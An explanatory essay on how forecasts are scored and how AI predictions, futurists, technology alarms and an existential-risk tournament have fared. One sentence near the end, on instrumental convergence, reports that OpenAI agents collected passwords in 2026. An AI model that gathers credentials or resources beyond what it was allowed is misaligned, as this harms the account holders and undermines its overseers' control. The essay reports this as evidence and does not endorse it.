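The Brier score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by misreporting their beliefs. His original version adds up the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2. Some researchers still use it, so two published Brier scores may be on different scales and not directly comparable.

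Statisticians call a scoring rule "proper" if forecasters get their best expected score by stating their real beliefs, as Gneiting and Raftery (2005) explain in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. The Brier score has this property. If you believe that an event has probability $b$ but you say $p$, your expected score is

$$b(1-p)^2+(1-b)p^2=b(1-b)+(p-b)^2$$

Your choice of $p$ doesn't affect the first term on the right, and the second is smallest when $p=b$. Scoring the plain gap between $p$ and $o$ would reward exaggeration. A person who believed 70% would expect a score of 0.42 for saying 70% and a lower, and therefore better, score of 0.30 for saying 100%.

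Prizes can undermine the incentive a proper score gives forecasters to report their honest probabilities. MacKay (2025) notes in *Who has the best probabilities?* that in a winner-takes-all contest, players just behind the leader do best by exaggerating their forecasts near the end and hoping to get lucky. A pundit who wants to be famous for one spectacular prediction has much the same incentive.

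The two rules differ most for events that a forecaster considered very unlikely. If such an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance gets a Brier score of 0.980, and one who gave it 0.01% gets 0.9998, which is almost the same. Their log scores are 4.6 and 9.2. Anyone who gave it zero gets an infinite log score, which no later forecasts can offset. Karger and colleagues therefore prefer log scores for catastrophes, where the difference between 1% and 0.01% matters a great deal.

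### The Olympiad forecasts

In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. In a tournament three years earlier, superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and domain experts had given it 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The table also shows how the same forecasts would have scored if AI had not reached that level.

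| | Probability | Brier, gold | Log, gold | Brier, no gold | Log, no gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.955 | 3.77 | 0.0005 | 0.02 |
| Domain experts | 8.6% | 0.835 | 2.45 | 0.0074 | 0.09 |

Both groups did badly, and a person who had simply said 50% would have beaten both. But the experts did better, and the log score shows by how much. The difference between two log scores is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, which is the ratio that Bayes' rule uses:

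$$\frac{0.086}{0.023}=e^{3.77-2.45}\approx 3.7$$

Someone who had thought 2.3% and 8.6% equally likely to be the right probability should now be about 79% confident in the experts' figure.

If AI had not reached gold, the evidence would have favoured the superforecasters, but only by a factor of $0.977/0.914\approx1.07$. Both groups expected failure, so it would barely have distinguished them. It would take about 20 such failures to cancel out the one success. If each group gave its same probability on 21 separate questions and exactly one of the events happened, their total log scores would be almost equal.

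One result can change your opinion a lot without settling who forecasts better. Events that both groups think are less than 10% likely sometimes happen, and each time, the group that gave the higher probability will look better, even if its probabilities are usually too high.

### Calibration and baselines

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so checking it takes many forecasts. Brier's paper includes an early example of such a check, using 85 forecasts of rain.

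| Forecast chance of rain | How often it rained |
|---|---|
| 0–19% | 7% |
| 20–39% | 10% |
| 40–59% | 29% |
| 60–79% | 40% |
| 80–100% | 50% |

With good calibration, each figure on the right would fall within the band on its left, but only the first does. It rained more often when the forecast was higher, so the forecasters could tell wet weather from dry, but they expected too much rain. Someone who knew this record could have treated a forecast of 90% as about 50%. The figures are rough, though, because the bands average only 17 forecasts each.

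The psychologist Philip Tetlock found a similar fault in political experts. He says in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* (Knowledge at Wharton) that events the experts were 90% sure of happened about 70% of the time.

Good calibration isn't enough to make forecasts useful. If it rains on 30% of days, a person who says 30% every morning has perfect calibration and never helps anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. MacKay explains a formula that separates the two qualities. Sort $N$ forecasts into bands, where band $k$ has $N_k$ forecasts that all state the probability $q_k$, and the events in it happen with frequency $f_k$. If $f$ is the frequency across all the bands, then

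$$\text{mean Brier score}=f(1-f)-\frac{1}{N}\sum_k N_k(f_k-f)^2+\frac{1}{N}\sum_k N_k(q_k-f_k)^2$$

The first term is uncertainty that the forecaster can't affect. The second rewards telling likely events from unlikely ones, and the third penalises poor calibration. Suppose half the events happen. A person who always says 50% scores 0.25. A person who says 80% for half the events and 20% for the rest, and is perfectly calibrated, scores 0.16.

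A score means little without a baseline, a simple rule that a forecaster should beat. The usual comparison is

$$\text{skill}=1-\frac{\text{forecaster's score}}{\text{baseline's score}}$$

so that zero is no better than the baseline and 1 is perfect. Brier gives an example with ten forecasts that scored 0.19 on his doubled scale. It rained three times, and saying 30% each time would have scored 0.42, so the skill was about 0.55. But nobody could have known beforehand that it would rain exactly three times. Brier therefore recommends using long-run climate records for the baseline, which is fairer.

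An easy baseline can make a mediocre forecaster look good. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a set of 1,499 questions, of which about 29% resolved "yes". Anyone who answered 29% every time would score about 0.21, so beating 0.25, the score for always answering 50%, would not by itself show skill.

For AI, the obvious baselines are that nothing changes and that the current trend continues. Both are harder to beat than they sound. In the tournament that produced the Olympiad figures, individual forecasters didn't beat either baseline, partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events or things that change slowly.

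Forecasters can also lose money by ignoring the trend. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who later helped found Mechanize, offered to bet against people who expected human-level AI soon. They bet at even odds that no more than one of several milestones would occur by the start of 2026, including scores above 90% on a test of competition maths and a training run costing $1 billion. One of the two later admitted that he hadn't checked the existing trends, which already implied that they would lose unless progress slowed a lot.

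### What makes a record fair

Forecasters must fix the wording of each forecast before they know the outcome, or they will remember having said something closer to what happened. The record must also include every forecast, so that nobody can quote only the hits or only the misses. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has never edited its past predictions and grades all of them in public. By 2026 it had graded 69, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses.

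That record is hard to judge because its predictions have no probabilities attached. The strict hit rate is 48%, which would be excellent if a typical prediction had a 10% chance of coming true and poor if it had an 80% chance. The report says that most of its predictions were long shots, which is plausible, but readers can't check how unlikely the forecasters thought they were at the time. Stated probabilities also stop forecasters from saying that something "could" happen and then claiming credit whether or not it does.

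Sceptics and concerned forecasters should answer the same questions. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) warns that people who choose their own questions can get a better Brier score by picking easy ones. It corrects for this by comparing each forecast with the average on that question. The two groups rarely answer the same questions unless someone asks them to. Sceptics tend to predict what AI will fail to do and concerned forecasters what it will achieve, so their average scores can't be compared directly.

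When forecasters answer the same questions, it is best to compare their scores on each question and then average the differences. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) explains that this can detect a small but steady lead, which would fall within the margins of error if each forecaster's average were calculated separately.

A fair record also needs many questions. In MacKay's example, a forecaster who is ten percentage points off on events whose true probability is 50% still has a 16% chance of beating a perfect forecaster over 100 questions, and a 2% chance over 400. As a rule of thumb, if two people's probabilities typically differ by ten points, their average Brier scores over 100 questions must differ by more than 0.02 before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. MacKay once won his department's World Cup forecasting contest by 0.002, ahead of a colleague who had copied the bookmakers' odds, and admits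 he was probably lucky.

The questions must be reasonably independent too. In the tournament with the Olympiad question, the superforecasters gave 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the results that AI achieved on three benchmarks, while the experts gave 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. Multiplying the ratios of the experts' probabilities to the superforecasters' for all four questions favours the experts by a factor of about 65. But all four results depended on how fast AI improved over the same few years, so a single mistake about that speed could explain why the superforecasters gave lower probabilities on every question. The true factor is larger than the 3.7 from the Olympiad question alone and probably much smaller than 65.

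Finally, the grader should have no stake in the result. The State of AI Report grades its own predictions, and tells readers to be suspicious of its partial hits. Five of the ten verdicts on its 2025 predictions were partial hits, and counting each as half a hit raises its overall score from 48% to 57%. Marcus took more care over his bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they leave the ruling to a panel of judges whom both must approve.

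Neutral graders also make mistakes. An expert who checked 100 of the 1,499 questions that AI systems had resolved found four wrong rulings, including one "yes" that should have been "no". Such errors hardly matter for ordinary questions, but they would ruin a test of very small probabilities. If 1,000 events each have a 0.1% chance, about one of them should happen. A grader who wrongly ruled "yes" on 1% of the rest would add ten more, and a well-calibrated forecaster would seem to have underestimated the risk elevenfold.

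### Hard cases

Some forecasts come true late. In 2023 the State of AI Report predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year. The report scored this as a miss, although it says later events overtook the prediction. That was correct, because the date is part of the forecast, but someone who expects an event a year too early still knows more than someone who thinks it will never happen.

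Asking for probabilities at several dates gives forecasters the credit they deserve. Suppose one person says 60% by 2024 and 80% by 2026, another says 5% and 10%, and the event happens in 2025. The first person's Brier scores are 0.36 and 0.04, and the second's are 0.0025 and 0.81, so the first has the better (lower) total despite scoring worse on the earlier date.

Giving credit for near misses after the fact is riskier. Collins recounts in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that Tetlock's experts often said their own failed predictions had nearly come true, but almost none made the same allowance for other people. When Tetlock adjusted the scores to allow for such excuses, the worst forecasters still did not catch up.

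A forecast can also be right for the wrong reason. Remmelt and Abramovitch (2025), in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, turned a sceptical claim about AI's usefulness into thresholds for the revenue of leading AI companies. Remmelt gave himself about a 25% chance of winning. Abramovitch gave him about 4%, mostly because fraud or internal turmoil might bring down one of the companies. In that case, Remmelt would win even if his argument about the AI business was wrong. He could also lose despite being right. A commenter on the bet pointed out that the crash he thought most plausible, a collapse in investment that left subscription revenue mostly intact, might not meet the thresholds.

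The best protection against mistaking luck for skill is to ask forecasters in advance for their reasons and for some intermediate events that should happen if those reasons are right. A forecaster who gets the intermediate events wrong but the final one right was probably lucky.

A conditional forecast, such as "if companies don't slow down, AI will cause a disaster", is scored only if its condition is met. If companies do slow down, the absence of a disaster doesn't count against the forecast. Ren and Khoja make several forecasts that apply only if humanity survives, including 75% for a treatment that substantially slows or reverses ageing before 2040. Anyone who treats these forecasts as unconditional will think Ren and Khoja are more optimistic than they are.

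Even a correct conditional forecast doesn't show that the condition caused the result. Governments might impose strict limits on AI mainly when it already looks dangerous. Disasters would then be more common after strict limits, even if the limits helped. Karger and colleagues avoid this problem by asking forecasters what would follow if a policy took effect immediately, but nobody can score the answers unless the policy did take effect immediately.

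Detailed scenarios are nearly always wrong somewhere, because the probabilities of their details multiply, as they do in the chain of danger claims. A scenario with ten details, each 80% likely, has only about an 11% chance of being entirely right. It is therefore too harsh to call a scenario false because one detail failed. But counting eight correct details as eight successes is too generous, because the details usually depend on each other. A fair grader would want a probability for each important detail and would treat details that share a cause as roughly one forecast.

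The hardest disputes are about definitions. Even people who bet on AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad used different terms. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a wager that borrowed the conditions of a question on the forecasting site Metaculus but dropped the requirement that the system be open source. A closed-source system could therefore win the bet without satisfying the Metaculus question.

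In another Olympiad forecast, Yudkowsky gave AI more than a 16% chance of winning gold, while the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave it less than 8%. People betting on the outcome in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* argued about whether a model could qualify by solving an earlier year's problems, since the AI was supposed to exist before the contest it entered. Both men worry about AI catastrophe, so they disagreed here about how fast AI would progress, not about whether it is dangerous.

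A literal reading can also miss the point of a forecast. In *Hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster uses two AI models to check predictions about AI-made games. According to the models' answers, one prediction is probably already true because online shops sell games advertised as almost entirely made by AI. The forecaster suspects that most of those games needed more human work than the prediction allowed, but thinks that current AI could probably meet the strict criteria with a good setup. Whether that counts depends on whether the prediction was about what AI can do or what somebody has done with it. Marcus and Brundage settled this in advance by telling their judges to consider what is technically feasible at modest cost, even if nobody has tried it.

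They also changed their terms after announcing the bet. One of its ten tasks had been to translate arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. After a mathematician objected, they limited it to proofs that rely on results already in formal libraries, or close to them. That made the task easier for AI, but the change was fair because both men agreed to it before the deadline and published it. It would have been unfair if one of them had insisted on it after seeing the results.

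## Past predictions about AI and past alarms about technology

Most of the famous old predictions about AI don't meet the standards for a fair track record. They include no probabilities, many include no date, and people remember them because they turned out spectacularly right or wrong. But any deadlines they did include have passed, unlike those of most current forecasts, and sceptics often cite these old predictions as a reason to distrust predictions of very powerful AI.

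### Early optimists

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI research, made four predictions in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), the text of a speech Simon gave in November 1957. Within ten years, they wrote, a computer would become world chess champion, a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, critics would find considerable value in music written by a computer, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about them.

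None of this had happened by 1967. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, thirty years late. The theorem is harder to date. In 1996, 29 years late, a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, but few people outside the field had heard of it. The Riemann hypothesis is certainly important, but Claude did not prove it until November 2026, 59 years late, and had a mathematician's help. The prediction about psychology never came true. In 1965 Simon made an even bolder prediction, that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. They could not in 1985 and still cannot.

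Conversable Economist's *1957* (2020) suggests that a field's most expert and imaginative people may be so excited by its advances that they understate the difficulties. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name, is a good example. The organisers thought ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language, form abstractions and improve themselves.

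*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) argues that the proposal would have seemed the most reliable estimate of its day. The organisers had built working machines and had divided the problem into sensible parts. They wrongly assumed that the same tasks would be hard for computers as for people. Computers could already do calculations that only highly skilled people could manage, so nobody had reason to think that understanding an English sentence would be much harder.

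Geoffrey Hinton made his best-known mistaken forecast in 2016, when he said that people should stop training as radiologists because AI would obviously be better at the job within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train radiologists and compete to hire them. AI did become good at many narrow tasks, such as spotting one kind of abnormality in one kind of scan. But radiologists also carry out procedures and advise other doctors, and someone has to take legal responsibility for a diagnosis. Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly and meant only the analysis of images.

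Hinton's forecast combined a claim about what AI would be able to do with a claim about how quickly it would be adopted, and it was most wrong about adoption, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. That error is a good reason to doubt his predictions of how soon AI will replace a profession, but a much weaker reason to doubt his warnings about loss of control, which don't depend on hospitals' hiring decisions.

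### What Dreyfus got right

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was the best-known sceptic of AI in its early decades. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, his 1965 report for RAND, he described a cycle in which early success was followed by grand claims, then by unexpected difficulties and disappointment. He predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade too, and that decent chess programs would not arrive for a long time.

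Armstrong and colleagues call his predictions "astoundingly prescient", especially since he had no background in computing. His reasoning was often right too. He pointed out that human language is full of ambiguity, that people rely on context to resolve it, and that they recognise objects through processes they aren't aware of. These were serious problems for the AI of his day, which manipulated symbols according to rules programmers wrote by hand. Researchers largely moved away from that approach after the 1980s.

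Dreyfus wrongly concluded that digital computers themselves might be near their limit and that researchers would eventually need a different kind of machine. In 1967 he lost a game of chess to a program at MIT. The systems that now translate ambiguous sentences and recognise objects run on digital computers, but they learn from huge numbers of examples instead of following handwritten rules. Dreyfus later said he had never called AI impossible. Armstrong and colleagues reply that his 1965 text strongly suggests a limit, and that graders should judge forecasters by what they wrote at the time.

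Dreyfus was right about the methods but wrong about what would replace them. The same could happen to Newport or LeCun, whose criticisms of language models might be correct even if someone soon finds a way round the problem. In Dreyfus's case that took decades, and for most of that time anyone who had planned on the basis of his scepticism in 1965 would have done better than someone who trusted Simon.

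Some famous objections to AI are not forecasts. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined himself in a room, following written instructions for answering questions in Chinese without understanding a word. He concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, but he accepted that a program might behave exactly like a person, so no achievement by an AI system can prove him wrong. His argument also gives no reason to think AI is safe.

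### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Simon and Dreyfus are only two cases. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, drawn from a database of 257 AI predictions made between 1950 and 2012. The predicted dates varied widely, with a standard deviation of 26 years even after the researchers excluded dates beyond 2100. More than a third of the predictions placed human-level AI 15 to 25 years after they were made, and the predictions that had already failed showed the same pattern.

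That distance is suspiciously convenient, since it puts AI close enough to be exciting but too far away for anyone to check the prediction soon. The researchers also tested whether people predict that AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, and found no evidence that they do.

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' predictions looked the same as non-experts', rests on a mistake. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace 2016) traced it to an error in building and interpreting a spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. Their public data did not divide the forecasters into experts and non-experts. The 2014 paper repeats the finding because it came out before the correction. Without this finding, the data don't show whether experts did better.

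The collection also has a selection problem, because people who expect AI soon are probably more eager to publish a date. In the early 1970s the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists, and their answers suggest that most did not expect human-level AI by 2014. The survey covered far more people than the handful who made well-known public predictions before 1980, but the database apparently counts it as a single entry. Armstrong and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts who publish predictions may differ from the rest of their field. If those experts are more optimistic, AI researchers as a group were less overoptimistic than the famous quotations suggest.

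People have long predicted that human-level AI is about twenty years away, but the failure of the early predictions doesn't show that recent ones are wrong. A twenty-year forecast made in 1960 was mistaken, but one made in 2012 refers to 2032. If human-level AI ever arrives, someone who has always said "twenty years" will have been right once, and the earlier failures give little idea of when it will arrive.

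Armstrong and colleagues explain why the date is hard to predict. Progress that needs only more work and money is fairly regular, while progress that needs a new idea can come at almost any time. Their example of a problem that needed new ideas was the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unsolved when they wrote in 2014. The proof came in November 2026, about nine years before forecasters had expected one, so this uncertainty can make a forecast too late as well as too early.

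### Science-fiction writers and futurists

Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues that AI could make this the most important century in history. A common objection is that nobody can foresee the distant future, so he asked Arb Research, a small research firm, to check the track record of predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they are known as the "Big Three" of science fiction, not because of how accurate their predictions were.

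Arb extracted the predictions from about a third of their nonfiction and paid contractors to grade them. The table gives the results for predictions at least 30 years ahead, as reported in Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. Karnofsky leaves ambiguous cases and near misses out of the hit rate, but the last column includes them.

| | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Karnofsky's hit rate | Share of all predictions |
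|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Some of the correct predictions were impressive. In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents on the screens of their phones. But he also predicted that ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the ground. On the predictions that Arb rated as difficult, Asimov scored 48% and Clarke 58%, but Heinlein got only one of 17 right.

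Karnofsky thinks the record looks "fine". Leech (2022) writes in Arb's own report, *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Both verdicts are imprecise because there is no baseline for comparison. Most of the predictions also had no date, so Arb generally assumed the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions.

*The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, had a similar hit rate. According to Open Philanthropy, a panel of eight experts graded its 100 technology forecasts, and about 45% proved accurate. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed the book for Open Philanthropy, thinks Kahn and Wiener had implied 90% to 95% confidence. Karnofsky concludes that past futurists were overconfident but could still make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of being right.

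The software engineer Dan Luu reached a harsher verdict in *Futurist predictions* (2022). Luu took the names on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded their predictions as written. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3% right, the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%. Several others made predictions too vague to grade. Luu found that the futurists tended to apply one big idea, such as exponential growth, to subjects they barely understood, and seldom examined their past mistakes.

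Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that within ten years medicine would add more than a year to life expectancy every year, so that people could in effect live indefinitely. He said the gain was already almost half a year annually, but in the United States it was about a fifth of a year. By 2016 he had moved the date to 2029.

For comparison, Luu graded some people he remembered as accurate. The programmer Steve Yegge got about half of his predictions about computing right. The economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his bets, mostly by betting against other people's wild claims. Luu admits that choosing people from memory could bias the comparison. Caplan's 100% and Kaku's 3% also measure different skills. Someone who always bets that nothing dramatic will happen will usually win, but will not predict a dramatic change until it is nearly certain.

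Luu thinks Karnofsky rounded his results up, because near misses should count as misses and Arb had marked some predictions right that said only that something "may well" happen. He also doubts Karnofsky's claim that current AI forecasts deserve more trust because they involve more work and state probabilities. One model that Karnofsky relied on gave transformative AI a probability between 34% and 88%, depending mainly on the assumed fall in the price of computing, which Luu says its authors had more or less guessed.

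This criticism of the method is fair, but a poor method can err in either direction. Karnofsky used the model to support a probability of more than 10% for transformative AI by 2036 and about 50% by 2055. After the progress of the past four years, those estimates look conservative.

### How Kurzweil got both 86% and 7%

Kurzweil gives himself a far better mark. His 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, made 147 predictions about 2009. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 115 as correct and 12 as "essentially correct", together 86%, and only three as wrong.

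Armstrong and colleagues split the same book's predictions into 172 statements and gave them in random order to nine volunteers to grade. *Assessing Kurzweil* also reports a lower score from a second group, whose grading was less rigorous because their list was not in random order.

| Grader | Predictions | What counted as right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 about 2009 | Correct, or only a few years late | 86% |
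| Nine volunteers | 172 statements about 2009 | True or weakly true by 2011 | 42% |
| Second group of volunteers | Statements about 2009 | True or weakly true | 30% |
| Luu | 59, with dates from 1985 to 2019 | True as written and on time | 7% |

Part of the gap arises because the graders marked different predictions. Luu used a list from Wikipedia because Kurzweil's business partner Peter Diamandis had linked to it when repeating the 86% figure. But that figure comes from Kurzweil's predictions about 2009, and many items on the list are about 2019. His predictions for 2019 did much worse with other graders too. When volunteers assessed them, 52% of the verdicts were plain "false".

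The rules on lateness differ as well. Kurzweil counts a prediction as essentially correct if it seems likely to come true within a couple of years. He argues that his critics said these things would take decades or centuries or never happen, not that he was a few years out. That is a reasonable point about whose picture of the future was better, but it doesn't justify marking a forecast as correct when it missed its date.

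Kurzweil also interprets his own predictions generously. He predicted that computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He marked this correct partly because people clipped iPods to their sleeves and could buy jackets with 18 pockets for gadgets, though a gadget in a pocket is not embedded in the jacket. He also predicted that computers would range in size from rings, pins and credit cards up to books. He called this essentially correct, but Luu marked it wrong because the prediction listed the sizes with "and", and only the book-sized computers existed.

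Predictions with several parts make a large difference to the score. If a prediction has three parts, and each has an independent 60% chance of coming true, the chance that all three do is

$$0.6^3\approx 22\%$$

A grader who requires every part of a prediction to be correct will give such predictions an average score of about 22%, while one who grades each part separately will give them 60%.

Graders can even get different results from the same verdicts. About 12% of the volunteers' individual verdicts on the 2019 predictions were "true". Luu averaged the verdicts on each prediction and found that only three of the 105 averages rounded to "true". His calculation is better than treating 12% of verdicts as 12% of predictions, but it is strict, because a single dissenter can stop a prediction's average from rounding to "true".

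The nine volunteers' score of 42% is the most useful of these, since they had no stake in the result and assessed a complete set of predictions. But only 27% of their verdicts were "true", and the 42% also includes the 15% that were "weakly true". Armstrong and colleagues find the score impressive because many of the predictions were specific. Luu points out that the correct predictions on the list he assessed were mostly dull, such as continued economic growth and wider use of hearing implants. Both agree that Kurzweil is a poor judge of his own record.

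Some of the predictions Luu marked wrong also look closer to right now than they did then. Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 computers would be making their own art and music. Luu was right to mark this wrong, but a few years later anyone could generate a picture or a song from a sentence. A sceptic who had said this would not happen this century would have made a much larger error.

### Alarms that were wrong, averted or early

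Sceptics often say that people have feared every new technology since trains, and that the harms they feared did not happen. But a feared harm can fail to happen because the alarm was wrong, because people prevented the harm, or because the alarm was early.

Some Victorian doctors thought that the speed and jolting of trains could injure the brain and make passengers violently insane. Newspapers spread the story, and by-laws assigned insane passengers to a separate carriage. The fear of "railway madness" is a good example of mistaken expert alarm, but a poor precedent for the claim that AI is dangerous, since there is no sign that any serious person expected trains to wipe out humanity.

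The biologist Paul Ehrlich opened his 1968 book *The Population Bomb* by announcing that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Luu lists more of his forecasts in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, which compares Ehrlich with a present-day AI sceptic. Ehrlich said that India could not possibly feed 200 million more people by 1980, and that all important animal life in the sea would be extinct by then. In 1971 he said he would bet at even odds that England would not exist in 2000.

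Better crops helped enormously to avert the famine, and India's population doubled while the average person there came to eat more. Ehrlich had written that the deaths would come "in spite of any crash programs", so the success of such programmes refutes his forecast rather than excusing it. Ehrlich, who died in 2026, was not merely early either. He changed "1970s" to "1970s and 1980s" in a later edition, issued a new warning in 1990, and said in 2015 that his language would now be even more apocalyptic.

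His mistake could have killed people, because he called food aid to India hopeless and wanted to end it. Dan Gardner, a journalist who has written about failed predictions, thinks India and Egypt would almost certainly have had famines if governments had followed this advice.

The year 2000 computer bug is mostly a case of harm averted. Many programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. People feared bank failures, power cuts and accidental nuclear launches. Programmers spent more than a decade on repairs, Russia and the United States worked together to protect their missile warning systems, and 1 January 2000 passed quietly. The fault was real. In Sheffield, an unrepaired computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave 154 of them wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

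However, countries such as Italy and South Korea had done much less to prepare for the Y2K bug and also had few serious problems, so the worst predictions were probably exaggerated. Programmers also knew how to fix the bug, by storing the year correctly, and by late 1999 governments were fairly confident that the fix had worked. Nobody understands equally well how to fix a superintelligent system that does not do what its makers want.

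OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 is the example closest to the present debate. In February 2019 the company announced the language model but released only a small version, because it feared people would use the full one for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

The fear was largely wrong about GPT-2, which soon looked weak. The delay probably didn't prevent much harm, since two computer science graduates had released their own copy in August. But the warning was right about the technology, though early, because within a few years people were using better models for all three purposes. OpenAI had also said it was unsure whether holding the model back was right, so the decision was more a precaution than a forecast. A precaution against an unlikely harm can be sensible even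 if the harm never happens.

Precautions can still be badly judged. In 2023 a policy group called The Future Society proposed strict controls on models trained with as few as $10^{23}$ operations. Meta had already released a model trained with more than that for anyone to download, and no disaster had followed. Proposals like this make it easier for sceptics to accuse safety advocates of raising false alarms, though The Future Society was not predicting that every such model would cause a catastrophe.

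### Warnings that proved right

Judging alarms about technology only by the ones that failed is as unfair as judging a forecaster only by their misses. In the 1880s people complained that New York's overhead electric wires were deadly, and in 1889 a lineman named John Feeks died on one in front of a crowd. In the same years Thomas Edison campaigned against alternating current, which a competitor was selling. A self-serving warning can still be partly right. Edison was right that electrocution was a danger, but wrong to propose his own direct current as the remedy.

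In 1925 the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that lead in petrol would slowly poison the public before anyone noticed. Companies sold leaded petrol for decades, and researchers eventually showed that it had harmed children's brains. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chemicals used in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy the ozone layer. Scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed to cut production of the chemicals. The warning was right, and the cuts prevented much of the harm.

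A handful of chosen examples can't provide a base rate, whether they show alarms proving right or wrong. A base rate requires a list of all the alarms that experts raised in some period, compiled without regard to how they turned out. The list should also record how far the experts agreed. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because he thought it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Leading physicists agreed that the collider was safe. AI researchers have no such agreement about AI, so the collider is a weak precedent for dismissing their warnings.

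One early warning about AI has partly come true. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for instrumental convergence, using the example of a system designed only to play chess well. In 2014 Armstrong and colleagues thought he had given strong evidence for the claim that AI systems could come to protect themselves and acquire resources, but that the claim that they very likely would needed further assumptions. The OpenAI agents that collected passwords in 2026 support the first claim, and those that refused to join in count against the strongest form of the second.

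## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

Kurzweil and Ehrlich chose what to predict and how to word it. In a forecasting tournament, everyone gives probabilities for the same questions, which the organisers write and then score as the outcomes become known. Several tournaments and expert panels have covered AI, and some included both sceptics and forecasters concerned about AI danger, so their results allow a fairer comparison than a collection of famous quotations.

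### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest tournament on human extinction ran from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 169 participants, 80 of them superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, disease or other large risks. Participants forecast alone in the first stage, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts in the second. The organisers merged these into mixed teams for the third stage, and in the fourth and final stage each team could read another team's arguments.

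Forecasters cannot be rewarded after the fact for correctly predicting extinction, so for questions about the distant future the organisers asked participants to predict each other's answers. They offered bonuses for predicting these accurately and for writing arguments that persuaded others.

The table gives median probabilities for events by 2100. A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people were left.

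| | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |

Reference sites such as Longterm Wiki still quote the two figures for AI, which differ by a factor of about eight. The gap was 170-fold in the 2023 study of sceptics and concerned forecasters because that study deliberately recruited people from opposite ends of the range.

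The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* points out that the two groups were furthest apart on AI, which is true in percentage points. As a ratio, their gap on extinction from nuclear war, about seven to one, was almost as large as their gap on extinction from AI. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and engineered disease. So part of the disagreement about AI seems to be about how likely catastrophes are in general, which arguments about AI systems would not settle.

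The participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower probabilities of disaster from every source. This gives sceptics only weak support, because predicting what a group believes is a different skill from predicting what will happen, and it may be easier for people whose own opinions are near the middle of the group.

The tournament mostly failed to persuade people. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, although they could earn money by persuading others. Participants who commented on the announcement blamed the format. One, whose teammates were a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, recalled spending about 90 minutes on one initial forecast, then waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the details. The format can't be the whole explanation, since the 2023 study also left its two groups far apart.

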